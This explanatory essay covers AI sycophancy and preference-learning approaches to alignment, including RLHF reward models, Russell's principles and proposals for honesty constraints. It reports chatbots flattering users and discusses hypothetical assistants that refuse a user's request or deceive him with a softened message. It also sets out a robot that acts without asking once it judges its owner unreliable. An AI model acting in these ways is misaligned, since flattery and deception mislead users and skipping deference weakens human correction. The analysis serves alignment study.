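People who like some agreement don't necessarily want more of it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, saving, and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided on their own, or after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning.

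Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought generous and less generous people closer together in how much they gave, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the two groups would move apart. The extra-flattering chatbot weakened this convergence, but it didn't drive people further apart than if they had decided alone.

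People don't necessarily benefit from moving closer together, since one side may have been right from the start. But on the tasks that had correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Accuracy is a less contestable measure of benefit than happiness or a willingness to apologise, because everyone doing a tax calculation wants to get it right. Accuracy probably improved because even slanted advice contains facts and users have learned to allow for the slant. Regular users of AI came closer together than other people did.

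Participants also rated the extra-flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. This doesn't contradict the earlier preference for supportive advice, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more flattery, not with neutral or critical advice. They suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. The finding doesn't count against either raw choice or informed preference, but it weakens the prediction that following users' ratings must lead to ever more flattery.

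How well a high rating shows that advice was good for the user may also depend on the kind of decision. Someone with a tax bill can check the chatbot's figures and has no reason to want a wrong answer, but someone who has quarrelled with his sister can't look up who was right and may badly want to hear that he was. His high rating is therefore weaker evidence that the advice was good for him, and no evidence that it was good for his sister.

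## Learning human preferences as a basis for AI values

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so flaws in the ratings can end up in a chatbot's behaviour. How serious this is depends on what the ratings are for. If an AI system should simply give people what they prefer, a rating is a direct but imperfect measure of its success, whereas if it should be honest or help people live well, a rating is only indirect evidence of whether it has done so.

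### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for building AI entirely around human preferences. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best means. Russell thought this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people can rarely state an objective completely. In a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, also titled *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagined a passenger who asks a self-driving car to take her to the airport and then hears that her child is in hospital. A car with a fixed objective would keep driving to the airport, even though her request was only a small piece of evidence about what she wants overall.

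Russell's short essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists his three principles. A machine should have no objective except to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. By "preferences" he meant a person's ranking of whole futures, as if she could watch films of two possible futures and choose between them. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts commands, inaction and even social structures as behaviour that can reveal this ranking.

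Uncertainty about a person's preferences gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to sell Ann's old piano. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the sale would leave her better off by 10 and a 40 percent chance that it would leave her worse off by 12. Selling has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, which is better than doing nothing. But if the robot lets Ann stop the sale, and she knows which is true, the sale goes ahead only when she gains from it, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Russell cites a general result that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to prevent her from switching it off.

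In the piano example, whether the robot should ask Ann depends on how reliable her judgment is. If she would make the wrong decision 45 percent of the time, letting her decide is worth only 1.14, and the robot does slightly better by selling without asking. If the robot already knew her preferences perfectly, it would gain nothing by asking. It defers because Ann knows something it doesn't, not because she has a right to decide what happens to her piano. The same argument from knowledge supports letting residents choose for themselves, and it gets weaker as the machine learns more.

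To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine also needs a theory of mistakes. Someone who loses at chess has made a losing move, but she didn't want to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that behaviour can't rule out absurd explanations, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible, even if the machine favours simpler explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the machine assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and that it give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. That seems reasonable, but a designer has to choose this standard of good reasoning, since the behaviour doesn't supply it.

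A machine that serves several people must also combine their preferences, and Russell considers what happens when their beliefs differ. Suppose Alice wants to see a film and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both will like a plan to see the film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't. Under such a plan, the person whose prediction comes true gets more of what they want. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's preferences end up with four times the weight of Bob's. Like the duellists, they agreed to the plan only because their beliefs conflicted.

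### Envy, kindness and changing preferences

Russell represents concern for others with a "caring factor". A person's utility is her own well-being plus this factor times the other person's well-being. Suppose Bob's factor for Alice is 0.5 and Alice's factor for Bob is 0. A robot that adds up their utilities weights Alice's well-being at 1.5 and Bob's at 1, so Bob's kindness benefits Alice at his own expense. Dworkin would call this double counting. Russell replied that Bob may be content with the result, as he would be if Alice were his newborn daughter. This reply is harder to accept if Alice is a flatmate who takes advantage of him.

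If Alice's factor for Bob's wellbeing is negative, she gains when he suffers. Russell followed Harsanyi in giving such malice little or no weight. But he thought pride and envy were far more common and worked in much the same way. If Bob loses 0.5 for every unit by which Alice is ahead of him, he gains 0.5 whenever she loses a unit, as a sadist might.

Russell hesitated to exclude envy and pride, partly because self-respect may depend on them and partly because they are hard to separate from affection. Suppose Alice's caring factor for Bob is 0.6, but she also loses 0.2 units of utility for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. Her utility is then 1.2 times her own well-being plus 0.4 times his. She will make the same choices as a woman who feels no envy and has a caring factor of one-third. A robot designed to ignore the envy and respect the affection would need to know which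 woman it was dealing with, but it couldn't learn this from their choices.

Russell's proposal excludes malicious preferences, which makes it ideal-regarding, as the same exclusion did Harsanyi's. So even on Russell's own view, "realise human preferences" is an incomplete instruction.

Another problem is that a machine can satisfy people more easily if it changes what they want. Russell's example is a social media system that maximises clicks, which does better if its users become more predictable. He didn't think designers could forbid all such influence, since any useful household robot will affect what its owners want. He suggested that machines learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable. Someone may welcome the new tastes she acquires from travel or thoughtful company, without knowing in advance what they will be. Russell called such processes "preference-neutral",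 though he accepted that some people would strongly disagree with the label.

A devout father may oppose his son's travelling abroad because he expects it to weaken the son's faith. A machine could follow the father's wish or the son's, and the son may want one thing at fifteen and another at thirty. Russell left open whether a machine should serve a person's present self, a later self or some average of them. Learning more about people's preferences wouldn't settle this, because even a complete record of what the son wants at each age wouldn't determine which wish the machine should follow.

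### How a reward model scores a reply

A common way to train language models on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any reply. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

The reward model assumes that people usually pick the reply they value more, but not always. In the general formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give, the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. With two replies, A and B, and a standard choice of scale, this becomes

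chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

| How far A's score is above B's | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Developers use the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. If 73 percent of raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one, the best-fitting scores put the flattering reply about 1 point higher. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 fit the choices as well as 105 and 104.

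The raters' reasons don't affect this result. Some may have found the reply kind, some may have believed it, and others may have hardly read it. The score also doesn't separate how many people prefer a reply from how strongly they prefer it. The flattering reply scores 1 point higher if every rater wavers and picks it 73 times in 100, but also if 73 percent of raters always pick it and 27 percent always reject it, even if the 27 percent care far more.

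When many people compare more than two replies, the combined ranking can depend on which replies they saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that this kind of training is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Suppose five raters rank a flattering, a candid and a rude reply, giving 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank them flattering, candid, rude, and two rank them candid, rude, flattering. The candid reply gets 7 points and the flattering one gets 6. Without the rude reply, the flattering one wins by three votes to two, even though no rater has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

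### How far the method is want-regarding

The formula doesn't favour any kind of content. If raters reversed their choices between the flattering and candid replies, the two scores would swap. In this respect a reward model resembles the neutral vote between push-pin and poetry. But it doesn't measure total want-satisfaction, because it ignores how strongly each person feels, and the raters are often not the people who will use the system.

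Developers also decide what to ask the raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one the rater would most like to receive. A rater who would enjoy a cruel joke may still mark it as harmful. Her answer is then evidence about a standard the developers chose. The resulting system is ideal-regarding, even though it learned how to apply the ideal from people's choices.

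It was unclear whether the preferences of Mill's competent judges made a pleasure higher or were only evidence that it was. When AI developers collect preferences from raters, the question they ask usually determines which role the preferences play. If they ask which reply is more truthful and most raters choose one that repeats a popular myth, the raters are wrong.

But the answers may still reflect what raters like. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that raters judging work beyond their expertise rely on signs such as fluency, confidence and length. A polished legal answer may therefore win even if a lawyer would see that it was wrong. In such cases, developers who want a truthful system train the reward model on raters' choices of what sounds good, as if those choices showed what was true.

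### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for the view that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They object that preferences derive from values. People judge options by values such as beauty, health or honesty, weigh these judgments against each other where they can, and only then form a preference. A system that learns only the final preference may lack the information to apply it elsewhere. Suppose Ann prefers a short recipe to a long one. She may like brevity, or she may have noticed a mistake in the long version. Her reason will matter when she asks the same system to summarise a contract.

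The weighing may also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $10 a month in one country should decide the matter, but it probably wouldn't. If each country is given a single numerical score, however, either one ranks higher or they are equal. An assistant that relied on such scores might steer her towards one country when she has no overall preference.

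Raz made a similar point about careers and pastimes. A want-regarding designer can accept it by letting the system record when a preference is missing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as keeping separate scores for separate values. They also accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. The objection is therefore to using one score for everything, not to satisfying preferences.

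Their more basic objection is that the theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. If most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a system trained on their judgments of harm will probably repeat it. Counting wants properly might prevent some of this, because the people the trope insults may mind it much more than everyone else enjoys it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most likely to be harmed, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These rules need not rest on an ideal, since maximin also protects whoever is worst off.

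But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe cases where a right seems to matter more than the balance of wants. Many readers would enjoy an AI system that reproduced copyrighted stories, but they suggest that the copyright holders might have a veto, perhaps because respect for other people requires it. Another justification they mention is that everyone would prefer a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. The first justification relies on an ideal and the second on informed preferences, so only the first would still support a veto if well-informed readers still wanted the stories.

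### Norms for an assistant

Russell tells a story about Harriet, who comes home hungry and asks her robot to make dinner. The robot replies that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and leaves. A machine that gave everyone's preferences equal weight might well do this, but nobody would buy it. Russell concludes that a robot like Harriet's needs some loyalty to its owner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more direct reason for the robot to stay, which is that serving Harriet is part of an assistant's job. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems could then follow different norms, as doctors and estate agents do.

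They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant would remember that it might be wrong about what the user wants. It would help people understand hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would take account of the user's deeper values, which may sometimes matter more than an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to calm a user who wanted revenge, and refuse to help with a direct attack.

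Developers already write down standards of this kind. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's work on model specifications, which set out guidelines for a model's behaviour, and Anthropic's work on training traits such as curiosity and honesty into a model's character. It also describes Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles and developers train it on the results. The public can read and dispute a published principle much more easily than the scores of a reward model. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree to the principles, and publishing them does not ensure that.

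Kazeev and Phan doubt that agreement is enough, because people with bad values may agree on bad norms. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get a permit, people might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people too poor to pay bribes also have a stake and would object. Whether objecting protects them depends on the procedure for reaching agreement. They could lose a majority vote, but if everyone had a veto, officials who profit from bribes could block a rule against bribery. Someone has to choose a fair procedure before the parties can agree on anything, and the parties' preferences alone don't determine which procedure is fair.

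### A floor for the assistant's conduct

Kazeev and Phan would instead hold every AI system to a fixed minimum standard. The system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must also be accurate, honest and lawful. They treat these last three requirements as constraints, so a system may not give up any of them for a better result. Suppose an honest explanation of a treatment would benefit a patient by 7, while an exaggeration would benefit her by 9 because it would make her more likely to take her medicine. The system must give the honest explanation, and would have to even if the exaggeration were worth 90.

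This rule excludes both flattery and lying to people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", because a system trained only on approval will learn to say what people like, and a system trained only on outcomes may learn to say whatever makes them behave well.

They want developers to check the standard against something other than approval. Developers can test accuracy with forecasting scores, for example, and judge a business plan by whether the business survives. But the user's own goal determines what counts as success. If she wants a small shop that leaves her afternoons free, advice that doubles her profits but fills her afternoons has failed. So under this proposal, the user's wants still determine most of what the system does.

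The constraints allow some compromise. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They admit that this falls short of perfect honesty, but accept the compromise because people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking. Lawfulness is the most doubtful constraint, since laws can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that they are defending predictable and impartial rules, not every existing statute, but an assistant in a country with cruel laws would still need to know which ones deserve respect.

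Kazeev and Phan also describe the standard as what people hope for when they reflect on the AI they would want. If that were its whole justification, the standard would rest on informed preferences, and would change if people decided on reflection that they wanted comforting falsehoods. But Kazeev and Phan say that accuracy must be judged against reality, not preference. This suggests that they would keep the standard even then, which makes it ideal-regarding.

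### Flourishing and the growth of preferences

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They compare current safety work to psychology for most of the twentieth century, which focused on illness and largely neglected what makes a life good. They take flourishing to include health, meaning, character and close relationships, and accept that its components vary between people and cultures.

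Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this could become paternalistic, and want flourishing to be "user-authored". One user might choose an assistant that helps her keep a promise to herself to spend less time online, while another might choose one that simply follows instructions. They contrast guidance that users have consented to with a system that sets people's goals for them.

If users really can choose, the proposal is closer to Russell's than its language suggests. The first user gets help with her habits and the second is left alone because that is what each of them wants. The ideal then matters mainly in deciding which assistants to offer and which one to make the default. That is still a lot of influence, because many people keep the default.

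Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus more on how repeated use of technology changes people's wants. They argue that interaction with technology helps to form preferences, which range from passing urges to lasting values. Suppose a lonely student asks a chatbot for company every evening. Each evening it gives him what he wants, and after a year he no longer wants friends. If the aim is to satisfy current preferences, nothing has gone wrong on any evening. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

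Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge how the student's wants changed. They ask whether such a change is coherent, based on good information and free of manipulation, whether the person endorses it on reflection, and whether it leaves the person with more power to act. These tests don't determine whether he should prefer push-pin, poetry or solitude. They can also conflict. A woman who enters a strict religious order may endorse the change completely but have far fewer options. Whoever applies the tests must then decide whether her endorsement matters more than her loss of options, and people who value autonomy differently will disagree.

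### The assistant's conduct and the user's life

An ideal-regarding principle, in Barry's sense, can set an ideal for the assistant's conduct, such as honesty, or for the user's life, such as having close friends. These two kinds of ideal make very different demands on users. An honest assistant could help Rawls's grass-counter find a well-trimmed lawn and tell him how long the count would take. An assistant that aimed at his flourishing might keep suggesting that he do something else, such as take piano lessons.

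Standards for conduct are therefore easier to defend to people who disagree about the good life. They resemble an accountant's duty not to falsify the books, which applies whatever the client plans to do with the money. They also resemble Rawls's partial ideal of the person, which required citizens to be just but let them choose their other pursuits. They may still disappoint someone who badly wants to hear that her novel is brilliant.

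The difference matters when a request seems bad for the person making it. Suppose a man who has just quarrelled with a friend asks an assistant to write a message ending the friendship. An assistant following a standard of honest conduct could tell him that the message may be hard to take back, then write it if he still wants it. An assistant that put his relationships first might refuse, or it might write a gentler message and let him believe that this was the best it could do, which may save the friendship but deceives him. Someone who thinks friendship matters more than the man's present wishes could still accept a rule against such deception.

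Kanwal and Tran would point out that the two kinds of ideal overlap, because no assistant is neutral in its effects. Years of candid advice may make a person more independent, or just more anxious. A developer choosing a standard of conduct should care about these effects, but can do so without ranking the lives that users might lead.

### Better questions and fewer ideals

Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that the problem is how developers ask for preferences. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer a flattering reply, and 30 of them change their minds on learning that the chatbot had instructions to take the user's side. Only 43 now prefer it, so its score falls from 1 point above the candid reply's to about 0.3 points below. Informing the raters has corrected the result without appealing to an ideal of honesty.

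Kazeev and Phan accept that it is an improvement to ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs were false. They object that people's existing opinions can still distort their answers, and that accuracy shouldn't depend on whether anyone prefers it. The wording of the question also matters, and there may be no neutral way to ask. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of deaths, although the probabilities were identical.

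Even so, better questions would probably fix many ordinary failures, since most people say they want accurate answers. They would not help much when someone understands the facts and still wants flattery, or when the harm falls on another person. For example, a man who has wronged his sister may know that his chatbot is biased and like it for that reason.

Critics of ideals can also reply that an AI system with a view of the good life would impose its makers' opinions on a vast number of users. This worry is more serious than the same worry about a town council that favours poetry, because residents can vote a council out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a related fear. They think a single powerful system built to serve all of humanity would more likely lead to "a tyranny of creator values". But makers still influence a system that follows ratings, because they choose the raters, the question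 and how to combine the answers.

Competition between assistants would reduce this influence over users' own lives. Someone who dislikes being told to exercise could switch to an assistant that doesn't mention it. But competition doesn't protect the sister, because her brother chooses the assistant. Standards that protect other people therefore have to apply to every assistant, whatever its user prefers. It is much safer to let users decide how they themselves should live.
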